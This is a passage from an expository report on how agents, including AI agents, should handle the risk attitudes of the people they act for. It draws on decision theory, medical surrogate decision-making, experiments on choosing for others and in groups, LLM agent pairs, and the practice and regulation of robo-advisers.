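Jonker also appeals to vulnerability, but in support of caution. He writes about powerful organisations and their relationship with poor people in developing countries, where a single drought or other setback can trap a family in poverty. He doubts that the organisations can learn these people's risk attitudes reliably. Workers competing for jobs have reason to seem more willing to face danger than they are, and moving from farm to factory may change their attitudes. He would prefer to let people take part in decisions that put them at risk. When that is impractical, he thinks an organisation choosing between options with the same expected benefit should take the one with the better worst case. This is a much weaker requirement than Buchak's default, since a higher expected benefit can still justify accepting a worse worst case.

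Hecht and Jonker seem to disagree, but they may have different vulnerable people in mind. Jonker means those whom a loss would push into poverty, while Hecht means those who have little left to protect. A delegate who knew only that someone was vulnerable would not know whether to be more or less cautious.

### Mogensen's objections to extending the rule

Buchak applies the default to future generations, arguing that decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should be very cautious because nobody knows their risk attitudes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that a cautious enough utilitarian might have to favour voluntary human extinction, since humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong. Pettigrew took this as a reason to distrust such arguments. Mogensen objects that respect for people's risk attitudes supports neither conclusion.

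His first objection concerns a fixed group of people. Afryea and Beom-seok have the usual preferences in Allais's problem, and someone must choose for them between two lotteries, each with 100 equally likely tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery E: Afryea | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| Lottery E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| Lottery F: Afryea | $1m | $1m | $1m |
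| Lottery F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Suppose that $1 million brings either of them 10 units of welfare and $5 million brings 14, and that both have r(p) = p². Afryea's prospect is worth 10 under F and 9.84 under E. Beom-seok's is worth 0.14 under F and 0.12 under E. Both therefore prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, the two lotteries produce the same pair of welfare levels and differ at most in who gets which. Total welfare and inequality are the same under both, so anyone who cares only about how good the outcomes are should be indifferent between E and F.

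Mogensen thinks that respect for Afryea and Beom-seok clearly favours F. If so, the duty to respect risk attitudes must come from something other than the goal of producing good outcomes. Consequentialists cannot accept such a duty, because they think that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we ought to do. Pettigrew's argument is about what utilitarians should do, and utilitarians are consequentialists, so it cannot rely on Buchak's rule.

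Pettigrew's own method averages the group's risk functions, with extra weight for cautious members, and applies the result to total welfare. It ranks E and F equally. Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function needs to be justifiable to the people affected, because other norms settle the probabilities and the values of outcomes. Mogensen answers that this requirement would still not be consequentialist. He also asks what someone who chose E could say to Afryea and Beom-seok. That person could say that E maximises risk-weighted total welfare given the pair's shared attitude to risk, but so does F, and both would do so under any other attitude.

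Mogensen's second objection is that valuing each person's prospect fails when some people may never exist. A person has no welfare level in an outcome where they don't exist, so their prospect has no risk-weighted value. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem, but it would make respect for risk attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-run future. Assigning non-existent people a welfare of zero would also avoid it, but Mogensen finds it incredible that they have any welfare level.

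A third solution is to value each person's prospect assuming that a particular population exists, add up those values, and then apply the risk function across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this with two gambles over three equally likely states, again with r(p) = p².

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | G: does not exist; H: 1 |

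Under gamble G, every state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under gamble H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method first values each person's prospect across those two states. This gives 2.5 each for Afryea and Beom-seok and 0.25 for Csaba, or 5.25 in total, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. H ranks below G, although it differs only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3.

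The two objections matter for agents whose decisions affect who will exist and for anyone who tries to combine deference with consequentialism, but neither counts against deferring to a single living person.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

Doctors and courts need a standard even while philosophers disagree, because many patients are too ill to decide for themselves. A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. The surrogate chooses as the patient would have chosen under the standard of substituted judgment, or chooses what is good for the patient under the best-interests standard. The cautious patient with two possible treatments would choose the certain loss of 2 years, so a surrogate using substituted judgment would choose it too. A surrogate using the best-interests standard would choose the gamble if they measured the patient's good by expected years of life.

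In the United States, surrogates usually apply these standards in a fixed order. They first follow any instructions the patient left, for example in an advance directive (a document about future treatment). If no instructions apply, they use substituted judgment, and they turn to best interests only when they have too little evidence of what the patient would want. Like Buchak's rule, this order puts the patient's known attitude first. But its fallback is the patient's good, which does not always require the most cautious option.

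American law has sometimes added a cautious default too. Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted it stopped. The majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can be corrected later, while a mistaken decision to stop cannot. Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable from the patient's point of view, since she cannot get back the years spent in a condition she would have refused. The disagreement closely parallels the one over Buchak's default, except that the majority could give a reason for caution that doesn't apply in the shoulder example.

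England and Wales use a single standard that mixes the two. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. In judging those interests, they must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would likely influence the person's decision, and any other factors the person would likely consider. The Act does not mention risk attitudes, but a patient's lifelong caution could fall under any of these headings. In *Aintree University Hospitals v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, but that the patient's wishes do not automatically prevail. A valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment, however, is binding.

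An AI agent built on the American model would adopt its user's risk attitude if it had enough evidence of that attitude, and otherwise act for the user's good. One built on the English model would weigh the user's attitude alongside other considerations, giving it more weight as the evidence improved. The English approach suits noisy measurements better because it does not require a sharp cutoff between knowing the user's attitude and not knowing it.

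### How accurately surrogates predict patients' choices

Substituted judgment requires surrogates to know what patients would choose. Researchers test whether they do by asking people who can still decide for themselves whether they would want a treatment in a hypothetical situation, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had discussed the patient's preferences.

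This is less impressive than it looks. If 70% of patients would accept a treatment, someone who knew nothing about the patient could be right 70% of the time by always predicting acceptance.

Patients who have already talked to their surrogates may differ in other ways from those who have not, so a randomised trial gives better evidence on whether discussion helps. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial that randomly assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates to several groups. In some groups, the surrogate saw an advance directive that the patient had completed, and in some of those the pair also discussed it. Neither seeing the directive nor discussing it made the surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate, though discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

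More focused preparation may work. In a trial by Song, Ward and colleagues (2015) with 210 dialysis patients and their surrogates, pairs who had structured conversations about the patient's illness and end-of-life care were more likely to agree afterwards about the goals of treatment. Some of that agreement may have come from patients changing their minds, but it would still help the surrogate choose as the patient wanted.

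One source of error is that people tend to judge others as they judge themselves, according to research described in *Making Decisions for Other People* (Harvey, Twyman and Harries, 2006). In one study of financial risk, this happened when the judges could empathise with the people they were judging. A relative who does this when deciding for a patient will apply their own risk attitude while believing that they are following the patient's, so in practice the deferential view becomes the permissive one.

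The 68% figure does not show how well surrogates know patients' risk attitudes. One scenario in the trial by Ditto and colleagues was a coma with a very slight chance of recovery. A surrogate who gets the patient's answer wrong may have misjudged how bad the patient thinks a coma is, or how much weight the patient gives to a slight chance of recovery. Telling these errors apart would require scenarios that vary the odds while keeping the outcomes the same.

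### Patient preference predictors

A statistical model might predict patients' choices better than relatives do. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want, find which personal characteristics go with which answers, and use the results to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. The surrogate could then take the prediction into account.

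In 2007, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a much simpler rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. The rule predicted patients' wishes about as accurately as surrogates did. It applies the same threshold for acceptable risk to every patient, so surrogates' personal knowledge of the patient apparently gave them no advantage over assuming a single risk attitude.

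Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version based on a language model. Developers would train the model on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, and ask it what the patient would want. Using evidence about the patient responds to a common objection to the survey-based predictor, which is that facts about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence for a decision about this person.

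Critics also object that even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice gives the patient no control over the decision. This is true, but it applies equally to a relative's guess. The objection may be a reason to value written instructions above both, or to let patients decide in advance whether a predictor should have a role.

A more practical worry is that a person's data may not show which risks they would accept. People's general statements about risk barely predict their choices in gambles, and their emails may be even worse at predicting whether they would accept a dangerous operation. Healthy people also tend to overestimate how unhappy they would be with a disability, so a model that perfectly reproduced their earlier opinions could still be wrong about what they would want once they were ill.

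When the personal data don't show what a patient would want, a language model might fall back on its own tendencies, much as relatives do. Current models differ in how cautious they are, so two models trained on the same patient's emails could recommend different treatments. Developers could check for this by running several models on the same patients. They should also report accuracy separately for patients with unusual wishes, because a model that always predicted the majority's choice could score well overall and still be wrong about every patient who wanted something else.

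## How people take risks for others and in groups

One way to choose an AI agent's risk attitude would be to copy the attitude of people who take risks for others, such as relatives, doctors and fund managers. That requires these people to be reasonably consistent. Researchers have looked for such consistency mainly by comparing the choices people make for someone else with those they make for themselves. They call it a risky shift when people take more risk for others, and a cautious shift when they take less.

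### The average difference and what it hides

On average, people take almost the same amount of risk for others as for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found that people took 0.009 standard deviations more risk for others, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) pooled 128 effects from 71 papers and found that people took about 0.10 standard deviations more risk for others. If willingness to take risks follows a bell curve, a difference of that size means that someone choosing for another person takes more risk than someone choosing for themselves about 53% of the time.

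The kind of decision matters much more. Batteux and colleagues grouped their 78 effects by subject matter and by whether the choices involved gains or losses. Positive numbers mean that people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Kind of decision | Number of effects | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | +0.55 |
| Money | 54 | +0.01 |
| Medicine | 15 | −0.27 |
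| Gains only | 30 | +0.06 |
| Gains, with a possible loss | 29 | +0.10 |
| Losses only | 12 | −0.26 |
| Losses, with a possible gain | 7 | −0.30 |

Only the figures for relationships, medicine and the two kinds of loss differ reliably from zero. People will tell a friend to ask someone out when they would hold back themselves, but they choose safer treatments for a patient than they would accept. The figures for losses are weaker evidence about the effect of losses than they seem, because all the studies of pure losses were about money and all the studies of losses with a possible gain were about medicine. A smaller review of 18 studies by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were 0.33 standard deviations more cautious for others than for themselves when a loss was possible, but no more cautious when only gains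 were possible.

These studies provide little evidence about serious decisions, because nearly all the money experiments used small sums and the medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical. Only five of the 78 effects came from choices made for two or more people, which is too few to show whether people grow more cautious as more people depend on them.

Most of the participants were also laypeople, who rarely decide for strangers. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other employees. Participants chose between a safe and a risky plan, for example for a pension or for saving jobs, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. On a nine-point scale of preference for the risky plan, those choosing for themselves and those choosing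 for someone else differed by 0.26 points among the advisers and by 0.05 or less in the other three experiments. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a shift as slight as the one Polman and Wu found. Wording did have a detectable effect: when Mayiwar described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, preference for the risky plan rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points in every experiment.

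### Why people might choose differently for others

One common explanation is that people are less loss-averse when choosing for others because they feel the outcome less. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Take a coin flip that wins £150 or loses £100. Someone who counts losses double values it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25 and refuses. If they count losses only 1.2 times when choosing for a friend, the value is 75 − 60 = +15, and they accept. Consistent with this, Ola Andersson and colleagues found that participants took more risk for others when losses were possible, but not otherwise.

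The pooled evidence gives this account little support. It predicts a risky shift for gambles that mix gains and losses, but Batteux and colleagues found no reliable shift for these gambles. It also can't explain why people are more cautious for others when every outcome is a loss, because multiplying every outcome by the same weight doesn't change how the options rank. A broader version of the idea fits the data better. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. If both tendencies come from emotion, weaker emotion should bring choices for others closer to risk neutrality, with more risk over gains and less over losses. The differences in the money studies run in these directions (+0.16 for gains and −0.26 for losses), though the result for gains is only marginally significant.

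Fear of blame is another possible explanation. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people choosing for others prefer sure gains because they can take credit for them, and avoid sure losses because others would hold them responsible. This predicts more caution over gains and more risk over losses, the reverse of the pattern in the money studies. Blame may matter more when the decider is held accountable for the result. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients because they fear legal consequences. They also cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others until the experimenters made them accountable.

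People may also be acting on a guess about what the other person wants. Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber found that people expect others to be less risk-averse than themselves, according to *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*. Acting on that guess would produce a risky shift, but it is unclear how often people do so. *Investment Preferences and Risk Perception* (Kling, König-Kersting and Trautmann, 2019) describes one experiment in which deciders invested as they thought the other person would wish and another in which they did not. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports that Polman and Wu concluded from their review that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict others would choose.

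None of these explanations accounts for why people take more risks with friends' romances and fewer with patients' treatments. Social values theory attributes the difference to people choosing for others what their society approves of, which is boldness in love and caution with health. The theory is hard to test, though, because researchers need an independent way to tell which risks people admire.

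### When deciders can follow the other person's preference

In most of these experiments, the decider knows nothing about the other person, so we can't tell whether a shift is an attempt to defer to them. *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk* (Ballyk, 2025) avoids this problem. University of Toronto students filled in two lists of 41 choices, one for themselves and one in which the same option would go to both them and an anonymous recipient. The order of the lists varied between students. Each choice was between a bet with an even chance of $10 or nothing and a sure amount, which rose from $0 to $10 in steps of 25 cents.

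In the shared version, students chose twice on every line, once in case the recipient preferred the bet and once in case the recipient preferred the sure amount. A student who chose the bet both times was ignoring the recipient's preference, while one who matched the recipient's preference both times was accommodating it. If a student accommodates only on the lines from $3.50 to $6, both people get the bet below $3.50 and the sure amount above $6, whatever the recipient prefers.

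Of the 96 students in the main analysis, 42.7% accommodated the recipient on at least one line. A change on one line might reflect indifference or a mistake, so Ballyk also applied a stricter test that required two lines, and 36.5% met it. The typical accommodating student did so on 10 lines under the first test and 14 under the second, equivalent to $2.50 and $3.50 in certainty equivalents. Far fewer students changed their choices in ways unrelated to the recipient's wishes. About 10% became more cautious and 9% more daring.

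Students might also match an unknown recipient to randomise their choice or to avoid having to decide. To test these explanations, Ballyk gave another group a slider that let them randomise directly, and varied whether students chose for themselves first. Matching was no less common among students with the slider, and not significantly more common among those who had not yet made their own choices. Both results suggest that students matched because they wanted to accommodate the recipient.

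Among students who accommodated other people's risk preferences at all, 62% of the risk-averse ones did so only for preferences that were risk-averse or neutral, and 73% of the risk-seeking ones did so only for preferences that were risk-seeking or neutral. These students were willing to go along with someone more extreme than themselves, but most did not accommodate someone on the other side of risk neutrality.

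The experiment provides no evidence about what recipients wanted. Nobody asked them whether they wanted a decider to copy their risk attitude, a question Thoma raised about cautious people who might prefer a daring agent. Only two people served as recipients for all the students, and Ballyk does not report their choices, which the method didn't require because students answered for both possibilities.

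The students in Ballyk's study also had a stake in the choice. Each received the same option as the recipient, so deferring to the recipient meant accepting a gamble, or a sure sum, that the student would have turned down. An agent with no stake has less reason to refuse to defer. However, the students could respond to the recipient's exact preference in that decision, which real delegates almost never know, and most still ignored it.

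### Professionals who know what their clients want

Finance offers a test closer to real delegation, because clients tell their advisers how much risk to take. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020) and *You can’t always get what you want* (Stefan, Holmén and colleagues, 2022) describe an experiment with 408 Swedish finance professionals and 550 members of the public. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided 100 kronor among two or five assets, and a coin toss decided the returns. In one round, the first asset paid 1.2 kronor per krona on heads and the second paid 3.6 on tails. Putting 75 kronor in the first and 25 in the second guaranteed a return of 90. Putting everything in the second returned either 360 or nothing, an average of 180.

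Members of the public could hand their decisions to a professional and request a level of risk. Professionals tended to take the request into account, but the portfolios they built for different levels overlapped considerably, so two clients who asked for different amounts of risk could end up with similar investments. Stefan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people perceive risk. Clients also tended to request more risk than they thought they had taken in their own choices, which suggests that at least some did not want a delegate who copied them.

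Kling and colleagues studied the misunderstanding in a laboratory experiment. Participants saw five labels that advisers use, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and marked what share of a portfolio they thought each label meant investing in a risky asset. Clients then chose a label, and participants acting as agents invested for them. Agents mostly tried to comply, even when their pay gave them a reason not to. But one person might take "balanced" to mean 50–70% in the risky asset and another might take it to mean much less, so an agent could follow the instruction and still miss what the client meant.

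Kling and colleagues also found that agents' own risk preferences affected their clients' portfolios. Stephen Foerster and colleagues had already found this among real advisers. The adviser's identity explained more of the variation in clients' portfolio risk than a broad set of client characteristics did. Those clients may have chosen advisers who resembled them, but Kling and colleagues assigned agents at random and still found an effect, though a weaker one.

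Advisers and clients can disagree about investments even when they share an attitude to risk. In surveys from 2024, described in InvestmentNews' *Advisors' equity recommendations often exceed client preferences, study finds*, advisers recommended that a retired couple with average risk tolerance hold 48% of their money in stocks, while similar investors wanted 39%. For more cautious clients, both groups chose around 30%. According to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *What Stock Allocations Do Advisors Suggest and Does It Impact Clients?*, the higher figure is good for many investors because advisers are better at judging the market's risks and returns. If so, advisers are correcting their clients' probabilities, which they can do while still deferring to their clients' attitude to risk.

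### How discussion shifts a group's choice

Committees, boards and families make many of the decisions that affect other people, and a group's choice can differ from the average of what its members wanted. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave management students a set of written dilemmas. In a typical one, an engineer must decide whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that may fail. Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk, first alone and then as a group that had to agree. The groups accepted lower chances of success than their members had accepted alone, on average, although most people had expected groups to be cautious.

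Many experimenters replicated the result, usually with an average change of less than one point on a ten-point scale of probabilities. They also found dilemmas on which groups reliably became more cautious, such as whether a couple with serious disagreements should marry. In general, discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarization, and it also occurs on questions that don't involve risk. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a deliberation event in Colorado at which groups of liberals moved left on three political issues and groups of conservatives moved right. It also cites recent work in which well-structured discussion made like-minded groups less extreme.

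One explanation for why discussion can make a group more willing to take risks is that members exchange arguments. Suppose that each of six people knows two reasons for taking a risk and one against. If they all know the same three, discussion teaches them nothing new and their views shouldn't change. If every reason is different, each person ends up knowing twelve for and six against, and may feel surer about taking the risk. The other explanation is social comparison, in which people who think of themselves as bold discover that others are just as bold, and take a bolder position to stay ahead.

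Experimenters separated the effects of social comparison and arguments by letting people either see each other's answers without discussion or read arguments without learning who held which position. Both methods produced shifts. In a 1986 review of 21 articles, Daniel Isenberg found that the size of the shift had an average correlation of about 0.75 with the exchange of arguments and about 0.44 with social comparison. Both processes seem to contribute, with arguments having the stronger effect.

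The dilemmas asked for advice to a fictional person and had no real consequences. Economists later paid groups to choose between lotteries, and the results were less dramatic. Robert Shupp and Arlington Williams (2008) asked individuals and groups of three to value nine lotteries, with chances of winning from 10% to 90%. Groups were more cautious than individuals when winning was unlikely and less cautious when it was likely. Ronald Baker, Susan Laury and Williams gave groups of three a ten-row price list like the one in Holt and Laury's experiments. On average, groups and separate individuals switched to the risky lottery at about the same row. But when the same people chose first alone and then together, the group picked the safe lottery more often than its members had alone.

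The original risky shift does not carry over to money in any simple way. This is probably because the dilemmas involve ambition, romance and family duty, on which a group may lean strongly one way, whereas a lottery gives people little to argue about beyond the odds and payoffs. A medical or investment committee presumably falls somewhere between the two.

### Groups of language-model agents

Developers increasingly let several AI agents make decisions together. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested whether such agents' risk attitudes shift too, using 800 agents based on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. Prompts made some agents cautious, some neutral and some bold. Each agent chose one of nine numbered locations in a foraging game, where higher numbers meant more food and more danger from a predator. The agents then played in pairs, and each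 pair foraged at the midpoint of its two choices.

Paired agents moved toward each other's choices, as 764 people had done in the same game. The cautious agent shifted more than the bold one, whereas among people the bold partner shifted more. Alone, cautious agents had averaged location 3.1 and bold ones 7.2, a midpoint of about 5.1, but mixed pairs averaged 5.7. A developer who paired a cautious agent with a bold one, expecting them to balance out, would have got a pair that leaned toward risk.

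That may have had more to do with payoffs than persuasion. Cautious agents earned 7.7 points per trial alone, while members of mixed cautious–bold pairs earned 15.9. Okada and colleagues found that agents compromised more readily when doing so raised their rewards. The agents also hardly responded to their partner's latest move, whereas people do. Pairs of bold agents did not polarize. Their choices averaged 6.9, slightly less than bold agents chose alone.

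Longer discussions do not reliably polarize language models either. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) compared groups' agreed positions with their members' initial ratings in 24 configurations and found an average shift of −0.09 scale points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. Prompting agents to express their values produced more discussion but no more polarization. By contrast, the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes simulations with thousands of agents in which those with similar views sought each other out and formed clusters that contributed to polarization. Polarization may depend more on which agents talk to each other than on the discussion itself.

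Group discussion can also change which outcomes LLM agents will accept. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that trios of agents that discussed moral dilemmas made more utilitarian judgments than single agents did. The harms in most such dilemmas are certain, so this is not a shift in risk attitude, but it could look like one to someone who saw only the final choice.

### Human practice as a standard for AI agents

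A developer who trained an agent to imitate people's choices for others would have to decide which people and choices it should imitate. The resulting agent might take more risks with its users' relationships than with their health, and choose differently when someone reworded the options. Some of that variation could be sensible, since patients may want more caution from a doctor than from a friend. But the data can't distinguish caution that serves the patient from caution that protects the doctor against a lawsuit, and an agent has no reason to copy the second kind.

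*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues from the same evidence that people would constantly be failing in their obligations if delegates had to defer to the other person's risk attitude or use one fixed attitude. Only the permissive view, which allows any reasonable attitude, fits how people behave. This weakly supports the permissive view for anyone who doubts that ordinary people are so often in the wrong. The support is weak because people also misjudge what others want, as medical surrogates do, so a delegate who tries to defer and fails will look much like one who never tried.

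The finance experiments suggest that many delegates try to follow a client's stated risk preference but fail when it is expressed in vague terms. An AI agent could avoid part of this problem by showing a user how much a plan might lose in a bad year and asking whether that is acceptable, instead of just calling the plan "balanced".

When several agents decide together, developers also need to measure the group's risk attitude. Even if each agent adopts its own principal's risk attitude, the agents may not reach a fair compromise, because they may settle on a level of risk far from the middle of what their principals prefer.

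## How automated investment advisers set a client's risk level

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017) describes robo-advisers as registered advisers that use algorithms to give investment advice online, often with limited human interaction. A robo-adviser applies the same rule to every client's answers. This avoids the misunderstanding that can arise when a client asks a human adviser for a "balanced" portfolio and the two have different portfolios in mind. Firms have run such services for more than a decade, which makes them a useful precedent for AI agents that act on people's stated risk attitudes.

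### From answers to a portfolio

A typical service has the client fill in a questionnaire, and its software turns the answers into a score. The score puts the client in a risk category, and each category has its own mix of stocks and safer assets. The software then trades from time to time to keep that mix. Some services, such as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, also use human advisers. According to *Who Benefits from Robo-advising*, Vanguard's service profiles new clients by their goals, risk tolerance, time horizon and demographics before proposing a financial plan.

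The US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances includes a well-known question about risk. People choose one of four statements, which range from accepting large risks in the hope of large returns to accepting no financial risk. Each advisory firm decides how many points an answer earns and where to divide the risk categories. Suppose a firm scores clients out of 100 and divides the scale into five equal bands, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in stocks. A client who scores 59 gets 50% in stocks, and a client who scores 60 gets 70%. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that robo-advisers turn short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways, so the same answers can lead to different levels of risk at different firms.

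Rebalancing keeps the client at the chosen risk level as prices move. If a client has £77 in stocks and £23 in a safe asset, and stocks fall by 30%, the stocks are worth £53.90, or 70% of the portfolio. To get back to 77%, the software buys about £5.30 of stocks. This assumes that the client's attitude to risk has not changed, though many clients would rather sell after such a fall.

### The portfolio formula

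Economists have a standard formula for the step from risk attitude to portfolio. Suppose a client puts a share w of their savings in stocks and the rest in a safe asset. Stocks have an expected return μ and a variance σ² (the square of their volatility), and the safe asset pays r. The model scores each portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for variance, where γ is the client's risk aversion:

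score = r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

Each extra bit of stock adds to the expected return at the constant rate μ − r, while the penalty grows at the rate γσ²w, which rises with w. The best share is the one at which the two rates are equal:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

If stocks have an expected premium of 5% over the safe rate and 18% volatility, their variance is 0.18² = 0.0324. A client with risk aversion γ = 2 should hold 0.05/(2 × 0.0324), or about 77%, in stocks, and a client with γ = 5 should hold about 31%.

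The same error in γ matters much more for bold clients than for cautious ones. Mistaking a γ of 3 for 2 raises the share in stocks from 51% to 77%, while mistaking 6 for 5 raises it only from 26% to 31%. In the model, a client with γ = 3 who gets 77% loses as much as if the firm had charged an extra 0.32% a year, slightly more than the advisory fee at Vanguard's service. A client with γ = 5 who gets the same 77% loses the equivalent of 1.7% a year and would have been better off with no stocks.

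The best share to hold in stocks also depends on the adviser's view of the market. If the adviser expects a premium of 4% instead of 5%, the best share for a client with γ = 2 falls from 77% to 62%, although nothing about the client has changed.

Firms also can't simply take γ from a laboratory task. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1969 that the formula holds for someone with the utility function that experimenters use to score price lists, if that person can trade continuously and has no other income. But the person who switched at row 7 of the price list had a γ between 0.41 and 0.68, so under the formula they should borrow and put between 2.3 and 3.8 times their savings in stocks. People seem to judge a €10 gamble separately from the rest of their wealth, so their caution about it is a poor guide to how they should invest for retirement.

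### Willingness and capacity

The formula has no term for a client's age, rent or job security. Advisers therefore distinguish willingness to take risk, which is how much risk a client wants, from capacity, which is how much the client could lose without serious harm. A retired gambler living off modest savings has high willingness and low capacity. A young surgeon who hates losing money may have low willingness and high capacity. Ross and Lo (2026) stress in *One Size Fits None* that suitable advice must account for both.

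When a client's willingness to take risk conflicts with their capacity to bear losses, advisers commonly let the lower one set the limit. A gambler who couldn't pay their bills after a large loss gets a cautious portfolio. A surgeon who could absorb the loss but dislikes risk also gets one, perhaps after a conversation about what caution will cost over 30 years, because the money is theirs and they might sell in a panic after prices fall.

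This practice defers to clients who want less risk than they can afford, but overrules those who want more. Capacity isn't really a risk attitude, though. Like Buchak's Alice, who needed exactly $50 for a bus ticket, a client with low capacity has a reason for caution that comes from what the money is for. An adviser who overrules a client could therefore say that the client has misjudged how bad a loss would be, without criticising their attitude to risk. That defence fails if the client understands how bad the loss would be and still wants to take the chance.

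### What the rules require

The European Union's suitability test comes close to requiring firms to use the lower of a client's willingness and capacity to take risk. Under a 2017 regulation that implements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm may recommend an investment only if it meets the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance, and the client can bear the risks financially and has the experience and knowledge to understand them. High willingness therefore can't make up for low capacity, or the other way round. The firm remains fully responsible for the assessment when software carries it out.

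US law requires brokers to make a single overall judgement about each recommendation. Under the current text of Regulation Best Interest (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*), a broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile. The profile includes risk tolerance, age, financial situation, time horizon and liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need the cash). The rule does not rank these factors or specify what to do when they conflict. An older suitability rule from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, uses the same list but no longer applies to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest covers.

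Robo-advisers that register as investment advisers instead owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in the client's best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* says the two standards generally lead to similar results. It tells firms to watch for inconsistent information, update profiles when circumstances change, and generally decline to advise clients they know too little about. COMPLY's *SEC issues regulatory compliance guidance for online robo advisers* reports that the SEC's 2017 guidance for robo-advisers suggests checking that questions are clear and gather enough information, and that the firm addresses inconsistent answers.

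In October 2026 the SEC (2026) listed "super intelligence" among its examiners' priorities for the coming year. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* that a September executive order told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that examiners will also check whether the volatility, time horizon and costs of recommended products fit the client's profile.

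These rules may not cover the chatbots that many people now ask about investing. Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers, dealers and people associated with them. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority says that it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that in the authority's survey of 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are thinking about it, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. In October 2026 a member of the authority's board acknowledged that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice is becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

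### How much of the portfolio reflects the client

All these rules rely on what clients say about themselves, and many people change their answers over time. Bakshi and colleagues looked at 3,712 people who answered the four-statement question in 2007 and again in 2009. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.47, and 41% of people chose a different statement the second time. The 2008 financial crisis probably changed some people's attitudes, but when Frey and colleagues retested people on a similar question after six months, with no crisis in between, the answers correlated at only 0.54.

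The answers also predict behaviour only loosely. Among American households of similar age, education, income and wealth, the share of financial assets held in stocks differed by about 10 percentage points between those one statement apart on the four-statement question. In 2022 data that used a scale from 0 to 10, each extra point went with less than one percentage point more in stocks. This may be partly because many people rarely change their investments, so these figures don't show that the answers are meaningless.

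Human advisers often make little use of clients' answers. Foerster and colleagues found that portfolio risk depends more on the adviser than on the client. Their study covered 5,920 Canadian advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017). The adviser still mattered after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between clients, including ones they could not observe. Advisers' own holdings strongly predicted what their clients held.

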